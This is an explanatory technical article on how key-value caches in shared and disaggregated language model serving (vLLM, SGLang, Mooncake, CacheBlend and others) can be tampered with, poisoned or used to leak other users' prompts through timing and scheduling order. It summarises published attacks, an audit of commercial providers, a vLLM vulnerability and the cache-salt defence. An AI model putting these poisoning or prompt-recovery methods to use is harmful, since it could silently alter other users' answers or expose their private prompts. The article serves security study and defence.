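# Tampering with key-value caches in shared and disaggregated language model serving

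## What a key-value cache holds and why changing it changes the answer

A key-value cache, or KV cache, stores the intermediate results that a large language model computes while it processes a prompt and produces an answer. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. According to the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), servers once held each cache in the memory of one accelerator (the processor, usually a GPU, that runs the model) and freed it when the answer was complete. Operators now keep caches for later requests, share them between users, move them to cheaper storage and send them between machines. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone who changes a cached state, or makes a server reuse the wrong one, can change the model's answer without changing the user's prompt.

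### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses those probabilities to pick the next token.

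Most of the arithmetic in a layer treats each token separately. Attention is the one step through which one token's vector affects another's. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer around it, and current language models still follow that design. In every layer the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model multiplies its query with the key of each token in view, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each sum by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

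Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d is the length of a key. Keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and that weight multiplies the token's value. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own shorter queries, keys and values.

In models that generate text, each token may draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore do not change when more text follows, so a server can compute them once and keep them.

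### Prefill and decode

The model answers a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, handling many tokens in parallel. It writes each token's key and value at every layer into the cache and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. At each step it computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, scores the query against all the cached keys, uses the scores to take a weighted average of the cached values, and appends the new key and value to the cache.

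For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a server without a cache would process about 4.1 million token positions, because it would have to reprocess all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. A server with a cache processes about 8,500.

The server still has to read the old states. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, Li and colleagues count TS + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions that the model reads during decode, again about 4.1 million for the same request. The model reads the cached states of every prompt token at every step, so an altered entry can affect the rest of the answer. Because of these reads, decode needs fast memory, while prefill needs fast arithmetic. Some operators therefore run the two phases on different machines (disaggregated serving) and send the cache between them over a network.

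### How large the cache is

The cache takes up a fixed number of bytes for each token:

layers × key-value heads × head dimension × 2 × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. For Llama's 8B model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and vectors of 4,096 numbers split over 32 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. The configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the model's number format as bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number. Each token therefore takes up 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of cache, or 128 KiB.

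Servers manage the cache in blocks, which are fixed-length runs of consecutive tokens. Kwon, Li and colleagues introduced this arrangement in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), along with vLLM, their open-source serving program. A block usually holds 16 to 32 tokens, according to *Tutti* (2026), a paper on keeping caches on solid-state drives. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 16-token block takes up 2 MiB, and the cache for an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 1 GB. *PrefillOnly* (2025) reports a cache of around 12 GB for a 100,000-token request to this model, which agrees with the 12.2 GiB given by the formula.

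Meta's engineers had already reduced this size by having four query heads share each set of keys and values. The model has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, and without that sharing a token would need 512 KiB. Li and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family needs 320 KiB a token, so one request of 128K tokens needs about 40 GiB, half the memory of an Nvidia H100. One hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens need close to 1 TiB. Operators began to move caches off the accelerator because of sizes like these.

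The size of the cache also matters for security. At roughly four characters a token, the text of an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 32 kilobytes, and its cached states are some 30,000 times larger, or about a gigabyte. A person can read the prompt and notice something odd in it but can't do the same with a gigabyte of keys and values, and filters that scan text don't check them.

### A two-token example

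A small example shows what a change to the cache does. It uses a model with one layer and one head, in which keys, queries and values are single numbers, so d is 1 and the division has no effect. The cache holds two tokens, with keys 2 and 0 and values 1 and −1. The newest token has the query 1, and its own key and value are left out to keep the sums short. The scores are then 2 and 0, and the softmax gives the first token a weight of e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88, and the second about 0.12. The output is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1), or about 0.76. The rest of the model turns a positive output into "yes" and a negative one into "no", so the answer is "yes".

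| State of the cache | Scores | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model computed it | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1 and −1 | 0.76 |
| First value changed to −1 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
| First key changed from 2 to −2 | −2 and 0 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 1 and −1 | −0.76 |

Both changes turn the answer into "no", although the prompt and the model's parameters are the same in every row. With the new value, the model gives the first token as much weight as before but gets different information from it. The new key leaves the first token's value intact but leaves the token with very little weight, so the unchanged second token now dominates. Weights must add up to 1, so changing one key shifts the weight of every token in view.

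The same reasoning holds for vectors with any number of entries. If someone adds a vector δ to a cached key, the score changes by the dot product of the query and δ, which is at most the length of the query times the length of δ. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) use this limit in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* to bound how far a change of a given size can move the model's next-token scores. The shifts they measured were well below this worst-case bound. The bound also doesn't determine which way the answer moves.

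Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested whether a real model depends on its cache this directly, using a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Lorup built two caches for the same tokens, one token by token and the other in a single pass. Rounding made the caches slightly different, and on 24 selected prompts the model wrote different continuations from them. Lorup then swapped the caches at all 48 layers without changing the tokens, their positions or the choice of the next token. In all 24 cases, and in both directions, the model wrote the continuation that matched its new cache. A second run, on a later version of the model, used 48 prompts that Lorup picked without looking at outcomes. The two caches led to different text on 43 of them, and in all 43 cases the continuation again matched the swapped cache. On the 13 prompts across both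 runs where the two caches led to the same text, the swap changed nothing.

This is a single-author preprint that tested one family of models, always using the most probable next token. Neither cache had been tampered with, yet even the small difference between them was enough to determine which text the model produced.

### The same words have different states in different contexts

A token's key and value in the first layer depend only on the token and, in many models, its position. In later layers they also depend on earlier tokens, because the vector that enters the second layer already contains a weighted average of those tokens' values. For example, the word "mercury" may be the same token in a text about thermometers and in one about planets, but after a layer or two its vector contains information from the earlier text, and the model computes the next key and value from that vector.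 Kwon and colleagues write that "the KV cache of one token depends on all its previous tokens."

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) names two kinds of cache. If the model processes a passage A and then a passage B, the states it stores for B form a conditioned cache. If it processes B alone, they form a plain cache. The tokens of B are identical in both, but the stored numbers differ. If a server then discards A and everything it stored for A, the conditioned cache of B still carries A's influence, although B's text contains no trace of it.

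*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cached states of a text on its own with those of the same text after various passages. On average, the keys deviated by about 50% and the values by about 25%. In a separate test, adding random noise to cached states changed the model's output at a deviation of about 20%. Random noise is a crude stand-in for the effect of earlier text, so the 20% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, reusing a passage's cached states after different text produces deviations well inside the range where answers change, and attackers have since exploited this.

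### The assumption that a cached state equals a fresh one

Every form of cache reuse depends on the loaded state being equal to the state the model would compute afresh for the same text. If the two are equal, caching gives a user of a shared server the same answer sooner. According to vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*, reusing the cached beginning of an earlier prompt "won't change model outputs".

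There is a good argument that this form of reuse, known as prefix caching, does not change the answer. If two prompts begin with exactly the same tokens, the model does the same computation on those tokens, and later tokens cannot affect the result. Zhang and colleagues set this out formally and conclude that an attacker without system-level access cannot use prefix caching to manipulate answers. Their proof assumes that the server matches the tokens themselves. In practice, servers look up blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint of the tokens, so the conclusion also requires different texts to have different fingerprints. It also requires the stored bytes to be the ones the model wrote.

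Even then, the equality is only approximate. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions affects the rounding, and a model that uses its cache adds numbers in a different order from one that recomputes everything. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using three open models and 16-bit numbers. Each pair of runs eventually produced different text, even when the model always took its most probable token. With 32-bit numbers, the differences in the text disappeared. The paper also found higher accuracy with the cache in 8 of 9 conditions and concluded that the drift is systematic.

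Lorup's results give less support to that last point. On 200 difficult science questions in a 16-bit format, the two ways of building the cache produced different continuations for 166 questions and different final answers for 49, and 20 answers changed between right and wrong. The totals were close, at 93 and 95 correct answers. In a 32-bit format, no continuation changed. The two experiments differ slightly, since Chodavarapu and Xu recomputed the whole text at every step and Lorup did so once, but both found that rounding alone can change the generated text.

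This makes checking harder, because a server that recomputed a block and demanded an exact match would reject untampered caches. It therefore needs a tolerance. Lorup's two untampered caches differed by about 1% in the 16-bit format, while Zhang and colleagues measured differences of 25% to 50% when the context changed. The models and measures differ, but a threshold between these values seems possible. A tampered block could still stay under the threshold, and recomputing every block would use up the time the cache was meant to save.

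### Tampering, poisoning and leakage

Someone can break the assumption by tampering, which means changing cached states directly by writing to the memory, storage or network link that holds or carries them. Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter cached keys while the model runs, through compromised serving software or a badly configured shared installation, but cannot touch the prompt or the model's parameters. Poisoning needs no write access, because the attacker sends ordinary requests and the server itself computes a harmful state, stores it and reuses it for somebody else. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work can do only what a paying customer can do.

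The distinction decides which defences can help. If a server cryptographically signed each block when storing it and verified the signature when loading it, that would expose tampering with the stored copy. A poisoned block would still pass the check, because its bytes are exactly what the model computed.

Tampering and poisoning both damage integrity, which concerns whether the model's answer is the one the prompt should have produced. Confidentiality concerns whether one customer can learn what another has typed, for instance from how fast a shared cache responds. Research on cache security began mostly with confidentiality. In October 2025, Hossain and colleagues noted that earlier studies had looked mainly at passive leakage. A month later, *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) made much the same remark about earlier work and presented an attack that overwrites parts of a running conversation's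 cache.

Semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them to similar questions, hold no attention states and are a different subject.

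## How serving systems came to share, store and move caches, 2023–2026

Early serving programs kept each request's cache in one contiguous region of accelerator memory and reserved space in advance for the longest text the request could reach, for instance 2,048 tokens. Many requests ended far sooner, and when Kwon and colleagues profiled such systems in 2023, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the memory reserved for caches held token states. They introduced vLLM, which divides each cache into blocks that can lie anywhere in memory. This recovered most of the wasted memory and made it easy for several requests to use the same block. Later designs kept the blocks for longer and moved them further from the program that computed them.

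### Blocks and block tables

PagedAttention, the method behind vLLM, manages cache memory much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. The server divides the accelerator's cache memory into equal-sized physical blocks and assigns them one at a time as a request's text grows. Each request has a block table that records which physical block holds the cache for each successive stretch of text and how many positions in that block are full.

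Suppose a block holds four tokens and a prompt has seven. The server might store the states of the first four tokens in physical block 7 and the other three in block 1. The first generated token fills block 1, so the server assigns another block, say block 3, for the next one. During attention, the accelerator reads the blocks in the order listed in the table.

Two block tables can list the same block. If a user asks for two answers to one prompt, vLLM stores the prompt's states once and keeps a reference count on each block to track how many sequences are using it. When one answer needs to write to a shared block that still has room, the server copies the block first and writes to the copy. This prevents one answer from overwriting states the other is using, as long as every write goes through vLLM's block manager. A program that reached the memory another way would bypass it.

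Kwon and colleagues found that vLLM had two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency, although its attention step was 20% to 26% slower. Sharing added to the gain in a translation test with a 13-billion-parameter model, where all prompts began with the same instructions and examples. With one example (80 tokens), vLLM handled 1.67 times as many requests as the team's best reimplementation of Orca, an earlier system. With five examples (341 tokens), it handled 3.58 times as many.

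Cached states could already leave the accelerator in this first design. When the accelerator ran out of memory, vLLM paused the newest requests and either discarded their blocks, to recompute them later, or copied them to the server's main memory and brought them back when there was room. The same server wrote and read the copies, and the paper describes no check of their contents.

### Prefix caching by chained hash

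In 2023, vLLM could reuse the beginning of a prompt across requests only if the operator had defined that beginning in advance. In their chat experiments, Kwon and colleagues discarded the cache after each reply to free space for other requests. Later that year, *SGLang* (2023) introduced a serving program of the same name that kept the caches of finished requests automatically. vLLM adopted part of this idea as an optional experimental feature, and its own prefix caching has been on by default since version 0.6.0, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026). Commercial model providers also use prefix caching, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to vLLM's documentation.

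vLLM creates records for all its blocks when it starts. Each record in this block pool holds a block number, a reference count and, once the block is full, a hash that serves as its lookup key. The keys form a chain:

key of block n = H(key of block n − 1, tokens of block n, extra values)

H is the hash function. The extra values identify anything else that would change the states, such as an image in the prompt or an adapter (a small set of additional parameters for a fine-tuned model). They can also include a cache salt, which limits sharing to requests with the same salt. Because each key is computed from the one before it, a single different token in the first block changes the key of every block after it. A match on the fifth block therefore means that all the text up to that point matches, provided that different texts have different keys. vLLM's default hash function did not guarantee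 this before version 0.11.

When a prompt arrives, the scheduler (the part of the server that decides which requests run next) computes a key for each block of the prompt in order and looks it up, stopping at the first miss. The model computes everything from there on. In an example from vLLM's documentation, blocks hold four tokens and a new 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier request. The server reuses the first two blocks, or eight tokens, but the model must recompute the third because only two of its four tokens match.

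When the server reuses a block, it raises the block's reference count and removes the block from the queue of free blocks. When a request ends, the server lowers the counts of its blocks and adds those no longer in use to the end of the queue. These blocks keep their keys, so later requests can still reuse them. When the server needs space, it takes the least recently used block from the front of the queue and deletes its key. A request's blocks enter the queue in reverse order, so the server evicts the end of a prompt before the beginning, which other requests are more likely to share.

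Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that a block in constant use never enters the queue and can stay cached indefinitely. The beginning of a popular service's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) may be such a block. If the block's contents were wrong, every request that used it would read the wrong states until the server restarted or demand fell.

The key also can't be used to detect wrong contents, because the server computes it from the text of the incoming prompt, not from the numbers stored in the block. If someone changed those numbers after the model had written them, the key would still match. vLLM's own code never overwrites a full block, but Yamamoto and Matsuura describe this as a convention that neither the hardware nor the operating system enforces. They found no integrity check on shared blocks in the 2026 version they examined.

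### Matching the tokens themselves

SGLang organises its cache as a radix tree. Each branch stores a run of tokens and the states computed for them, and texts with the same beginning share a path from the root. Two chats with the same system prompt, for example, share a branch until the users' messages differ. For a new prompt, the server follows the tree as far as the tokens match, reuses the states along that path and computes the rest.

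Because the server compares tokens rather than fingerprints, it can't mistake two different texts for each other, but SGLang does identify images by a hash. The paper's design also stored states in units of one token, so in the example above it could have reused all 10 matching tokens instead of eight. To free space, SGLang removes the least recently used leaf (the end of a branch) and keeps the shared beginnings for longer. An older version of vLLM's documentation describes a similar order, in which the block at the end of the longest prefix is removed first when several blocks were last used at the same time.

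SGLang's developers reported up to 6.4 times the throughput of earlier systems, a gain that reflects parallel execution and faster generation of structured output as well as prefix reuse. Chats with long answers gained almost nothing, because most of their time went into decode. In a month of real use on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, the server found 74.1% of prompt tokens in the cache for one model and 52.4% for another. For the first model, the average wait for the first token fell by a factor of 1.7. Maintaining the tree took only 0.2 of 74.3 seconds in a test with no reuse.

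These savings explain why prefix caching became standard. However, both designs check only the text before reusing a cached state. SGLang's tree rules out confusion between prompts, but like vLLM's table, it would return a state that had been altered.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefix caching did not stop long new prompts from delaying answers already in progress, because a server that adds such a prompt to a batch must still run its prefill. Servers can split the prompt into chunks and process them between decode steps, but the chunk size trades throughput against delay between output tokens. *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) reports 20% more throughput with chunks of 1,000 tokens than with chunks of 512, but 30% more delay.

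Two systems published in 2024, Splitwise and DistServe, run the prefill and decode phases on different groups of accelerators. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes Splitwise as designed to reduce cost and power. DistServe was designed to increase goodput, the number of requests a system completes within its latency targets. Operators can also size the two groups separately and give each the hardware that suits it.

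A cached state now passes through more machines. The prefill machine computes it and sends it over the network, often one layer at a time while it computes later layers. The decode machine stores it in memory and uses it to generate the answer. Many systems use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory directly. In a one-sided write, the receiving machine's processor takes no part, so no software there inspects the data as it arrives. The decode machine could check the states before using them, though this would take time.

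Masood and colleagues note that in vLLM's disaggregated mode, the decode machine recalculates the first token after it receives the cache. A cache altered in transit could therefore affect the whole answer, including the first token.

On eight AMD accelerators, four for each phase, Masood and colleagues found that transferring the cache reduced vLLM's throughput by an average factor of 1.4 and lengthened the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.9. The delay is longer on slower networks. On rented cloud machines with 25-gigabit links, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *SMARTGEN* that moving the cache for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as the prefill computation. By the formula for cache size, a cache of that length is 6.3 GB for Llama 3.1 8B, which takes about two seconds to send over such a link. Luo and Shen's system sends the most important states first and lets the decode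 machine fetch others from another machine while it is already generating the answer. This cut the wait for the second token by a factor of up to 4.3.

Sources disagree on how widely operators use disaggregation. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calls it the standard architecture for large-scale serving, and Luo and colleagues call it widely adopted. Masood and colleagues, who work for AMD and propose running both phases on one accelerator, consider adoption still limited because the systems are hard to tune. They also say disaggregation can be counterproductive on one or a few machines. Both views could be correct if large providers use disaggregation and small installations mostly do not.

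### Shared pools and cheaper storage

Once serving systems were sending caches between machines, operators could also store them along the way. Mooncake, Moonshot AI's system, puts a shared cache layer between the prefill and decode clusters and keeps the caches in a pool of main memory. Moonshot AI has since worked with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's Dynamo, and those programs have adopted similar designs.

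Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Keep or Not to Keep*, describe the path of a block through such a system. A prefill machine computes the block and, if it seems worth keeping, writes it to the pool. When another request begins with the same text, the system sends the block from the pool to whichever decode machine has the request. If neither the pool nor a prefill machine holds the block, a prefill machine computes it again. The machine that reads a block may therefore never have exchanged a message with the one that computed it, and the request that produced the block may have ended long before.

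Offloading helps because main memory and disks hold far more than an accelerator. Luo and colleagues cite hit rates of 60% to 90% for long prompts. Liu and colleagues built a pool that uses a small predictor to decide which blocks to keep. It cut the wait for the first token by up to 56% compared with a system that recomputed everything, and by up to 33% compared with a pool run in the style of Mooncake. In the public request records they studied, the most popular 5% of image and video prefixes accounted for more than half of all hits on such prefixes. Someone who could write to a few popular blocks could therefore influence a large share of the answers without access to the rest.

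LMCache, an open-source caching layer, does a similar job for vLLM. It moves caches between faster and slower storage and can compress them. It also lets vLLM use InfiniStore, a separate store that machines reach by RDMA. More software now needs to write cached states than on the single server of 2023: the serving program, the caching layer, the transfer library and the store itself. Errors in any of them can expose the cache, and researchers have found such errors in transfer software.

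A lookup in a shared store also has to identify the model, because two models compute different states for the same words. In *PrefillShare*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave fine-tuned versions of a model an increasing share of the original model's cache, and the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems fell and eventually collapsed. Fine-tuning each version to work from the original model's cache brought accuracy to within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. One prefill machine could then serve several specialised models, which doubled throughput in a test with four of them.

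In this arrangement, a cached state no longer equals what the specialised model reading it would compute. A checker could still compare a suspicious block with a freshly computed one, but would have to compute it with the original model. An altered block could also mislead every specialised model that read it.

### Reusing text that is not at the beginning

Prefix caching does little for services that answer questions from documents. Such a service searches a collection, puts a few relevant passages into the prompt and then adds the user's question. Which passages appear, and in what order, varies from prompt to prompt. If one user's prompt contains passages A, B, C and the next user's contains B, A, C, the server reuses none of the cached passages because the two prompts differ from the start.

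Position-independent reuse avoids this problem by storing the states of each passage separately and joining them in whatever order the prompt requires. Prompt Cache, a system from late 2023, reused pieces of text in this way. The method can reduce accuracy because the stored states lack the influence of the text that now precedes them. Many models encode positions in a form that lets software correct a key when its token moves, but this correction cannot add the missing influence. In the example, if A refers to "the company" and B names it, the stored states of A contain no link between the two. The SGLang developers put Prompt Cache's loss of accuracy at up to 43%. They were describing a competing method and gave the figure without an experiment of their own, so it is best read as a worst case.

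CacheBlend, presented at a systems conference in 2025, reduces the problem through selective recomputation. The server loads the stored states of all the passages, then replaces the keys and values of a small share of the tokens at each layer with new ones computed with the preceding passages in view. If it recomputed one token in ten in the example, the model would process 300 tokens instead of 3,000. The method gains most from recomputing the tokens whose states the new context would change most. LMCache, which builds on the same line of work, also reuses caches across requests. *Prefill-as-a-Service* credits CacheBlend and a later system, FusionRAG, with significantly shorter waits for the first token, and describes the caches they reuse as "approximately matched".

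In prefix caching, the chained hash covers all the text that influenced a block. A lookup key for a separate passage covers only that passage, so it would match a conditioned cache, taken from a request in which other text came first, as well as a plain one. Recomputing a tenth of the tokens leaves the other nine tenths of the stored states unchanged.

*Context Language Models* (September 2026) adds a patch to SGLang for conversations from which the system has removed some text, such as a model's intermediate reasoning. Ordinary prefix matching would stop at the gap, but the patch also reuses the cached states of the tokens after it. The model computed those states while the removed text was present, so they can still reflect it. The patch keeps them in slots private to the session and never puts them in the shared tree, so any distortion stays within the conversation that caused it. If no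 slot is free, the server recomputes the states.

### Caches that cross between data centres

Until recently, the size of the cache kept prefill and decode machines in the same building. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service*, a single eight-accelerator server running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with conventional attention, produces about 60 gigabits of cache a second when processing 32,000-token prompts. Ordinary links between data centres can't carry that much data from every server in a cluster.

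Newer hybrid models use full attention in only some of their layers, and the others keep a fixed-size summary of the text. The paper's example, an internal Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters, needs 701 MiB for a 32,000-token prompt. By the formula for cache size, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B needs about 4 GiB. However, the server can reuse a summary only if the new prompt matches all the text summarized, while it can reuse the cache from full-attention layers block by block.

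The proposed system sends a request to a remote prefill cluster if more than about 19,400 of its tokens are missing from the cache, and handles other requests locally. In the case study, about half the requests went to the remote cluster, and transferring their caches used 13 of the 100 gigabits per second available between the sites. Throughput was 54% higher than with a single local cluster, or about 15% higher at equal cost. These figures come from a mathematical model based on measurements of real hardware, not from a service in operation.

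The cached states travel between the two sites over several parallel TCP connections on private links. Each site also stores caches in main memory and on solid-state drives, and a global manager records where to find the cache for each text. When there is spare capacity, the system can copy caches from one site to the other. The paper explains how the software detects congestion and lost data, but it describes no way to check that a received cache is the one the remote cluster computed. TCP's checksum catches accidental errors, but anyone able to change the data could recalculate it. An attacker could also target the manager's records, because a false entry could direct a request to the wrong states without any change to the states themselves.

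The table lists where each design stores or moves cached states, which is also where someone with access could change them. The last column gives the condition for reuse, which in every row concerns the text or the request and never the stored numbers.

| Design | Where a cached state could be written | Condition for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| PagedAttention in vLLM (2023) | Accelerator memory; main memory while a request is paused | The request's block table lists the block |
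| SGLang's radix tree (2023) | Accelerator memory | Same tokens from the start; same hash for images |
| Prefix caching in vLLM | Accelerator memory | Same chained hash, including any cache salt |
| Splitwise and DistServe (2024) | Accelerator memory on the prefill and decode machines; the link between them | The cache belongs to the request in progress |
| Mooncake and LMCache | Accelerator memory; main memory; remote stores; the links between machines | Same text as the stored entry |
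| CacheBlend (2025) | Wherever the server stores the passages; accelerator memory | Same passage, whatever stands before it |
| *PrefillShare* (2026) | Accelerator memory on the shared prefill machines and the decode machines; the links between them | Same text, processed by the original model |
| *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) | Accelerator memory; main memory and solid-state drives at each site; the link between data centres | Same text from the start; same full length for fixed-size summaries |
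| Patch in *Context Language Models* (2026) | Accelerator memory, in slots private to one session | Tokens that remain in the same session after an edit |

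## Timing leaks and the separation of tenants, 2024–2026

The first attacks on shared caches, in 2024, tried to read other people's prompts rather than change the model's answers. If prefix caching leaves the output unchanged, as vLLM's documentation claimed, a customer can detect reuse only through speed, so researchers first studied what response times reveal. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks had already extracted data by timing a processor's cache.

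### What a fast answer reveals

On a cache hit, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the saving for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100. Computing one token's states takes about 45 microseconds, while loading them from the cache takes about 0.35 microseconds, roughly 130 times less. Network and scheduling delays easily hide the saving on one token, but a cached prefix of 1,000 tokens saves about 45 milliseconds.

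Suppose a law firm sends a draft contract to a shared service for a summary, and a rival who has a copy of the draft sends the same text. If the rival's answer starts unusually fast, someone else has sent that text recently. Attackers who don't have the text must guess it piece by piece, checking each guess by how fast the answer starts.

Song and colleagues tested the simpler case with a document summariser they built on the commercial API of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. All users' requests went through the developer's single account, as is common in such applications. An ordinary user of the summariser could tell which of 200 listed documents another user had uploaded, with 89% accuracy and a false positive rate of 5%.

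### Recovering unknown prompts on test servers

Song and colleagues ran SGLang on a local network to test whether an attacker could recover a system prompt. They drew 200 secret prompts from a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic ones and trained a small model on the rest to propose likely next tokens. With ten measurements per guess, they recognised 99% of cache hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits. They recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token. Most recoveries were short, averaging under 12 tokens even for the best 100 of the 200 prompts, and the longest was 81. The small model often failed to propose the right token, and this limited the attack more than the timing did.

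*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security symposium, describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses a different signal, the order in which answers come back. SGLang's scheduler first serves the waiting requests that have the longest match in the cache, so it answers a correct guess before the wrong ones. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, PromptPeek recovered at least part of 95% of prompts when the attacker knew nothing in advance, 98% of templates when the attacker knew the user's input, and 99% of inputs when the attacker knew the template. Without prior knowledge, it recovered 81% of a prompt on average and needed 126 to 212 guesses per token. Knowing the template greatly reduced the number of requests needed. For one fitness template, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

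Laboratory conditions favoured the attackers. Wu and colleagues measured costs with a single victim and left out the filler requests the method also needs. In a busier simulation with more than 200 users, the attack recovered shorter text because other requests pushed the victim's blocks out of memory. The researchers did not try a public cloud, where a guess may reach a different accelerator from the one holding the victim's cache.

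Both attacks also depend on SGLang's ability to match prompts one token at a time. When Song and colleagues required a match of at least four tokens, the share of tokens they recovered fell from 91.5% to 49%, and the number of queries per token more than doubled. In vLLM, an attacker must usually guess a whole block of 16 tokens. According to Song and colleagues, another attack, InputSnatch, guessed whole blocks only when the attacker already knew the prompt's fixed structure.

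### An audit of commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 commercial providers shared caches between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then timed a second prompt that repeated the first 95% of it. They compared 250 such timings with 250 timings of fresh random prompts, and accepted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They began with a single account and, if that showed caching, went on to two accounts in the same organisation and then to accounts in different organisations.

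Researchers detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model.

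Song and colleagues checked 11 services in August 2024 and reported cache sharing at seven. However, the test they describe repeats identical requests and doesn't compare accounts, so it is better evidence of caching than of sharing between customers.

Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown text from any commercial service. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and each guess entered the cache and spoiled the next measurement. They considered the laboratory attacks unlikely to threaten real services at the time.

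By 2026, attackers no longer had to rely on timing, because some providers stated in each response how many prompt tokens came from the cache. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this count to recover eight consecutive tokens that one of their own test accounts had sent through a commercial service. Each token was one of only four known words, so they recovered 16 bits. That is far from reading free text, but using the count avoided the timing noise that had stopped Gu and colleagues.

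The 2024 audit also found limited evidence about integrity. When Gu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to OpenAI's embedding model, the numbers in the fast responses differed from those in most of the slow ones by about 0.0001 or less. They suspect that the service stored cached states at lower precision, which would mean that caching slightly changed the output.

### vLLM's advisory and the cache salt

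In May 2025, vLLM's developers published an advisory about the timing leak. According to the copy in OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker could tell cache hits from misses once the matching prefix reached eight tokens, with a score of 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. MITRE's official record, *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), lists the flaw as CVE-2025-46570, with a severity of 2.6 out of 10, a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity.

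The remedy came from a code change that the contributor dr75 (2025) had proposed in April. It lets each request carry an optional cache salt, which the server adds to the hash of the first block:

key of block 1 = H(tokens of block 1, salt)

The salt appears only in the first block's key, but it changes every later key in the chain. Suppose four users send the same 64-token instructions, which fill four blocks. Alice and Bob use the salt "red", Carol uses "blue" and Dave uses none. Bob can reuse Alice's four blocks. Carol's keys match nobody else's, so the server computes her blocks again, and Dave can share only with other requests that have no salt. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a paper on preventing these leaks, dates the feature to vLLM 0.9.

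In September 2026, vLLM's documentation still described the salt as optional. The salt is off by default and prefix caching is on, so an operator who changes neither setting runs one cache for all users. W&B, which sells access to hosted models, also applies prefix caching automatically and leaves it to customers to set the salt.

vLLM's salt is a value in the request and does not prove who sent it. If customers choose their own salts, anyone who learns another customer's salt can join that customer's group. Sun and colleagues recommend deriving the separating value from the customer's authenticated identity, which a gateway in front of the server can do.

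### Where commercial services separate their customers

According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, on its own API, but by organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic's separation has become finer since 2024, when Gu and colleagues found that it shared caches across an organisation. DeepSeek told its customers in 2024 that it separated caches by user, and the cached-token counts in its responses were consistent with this.

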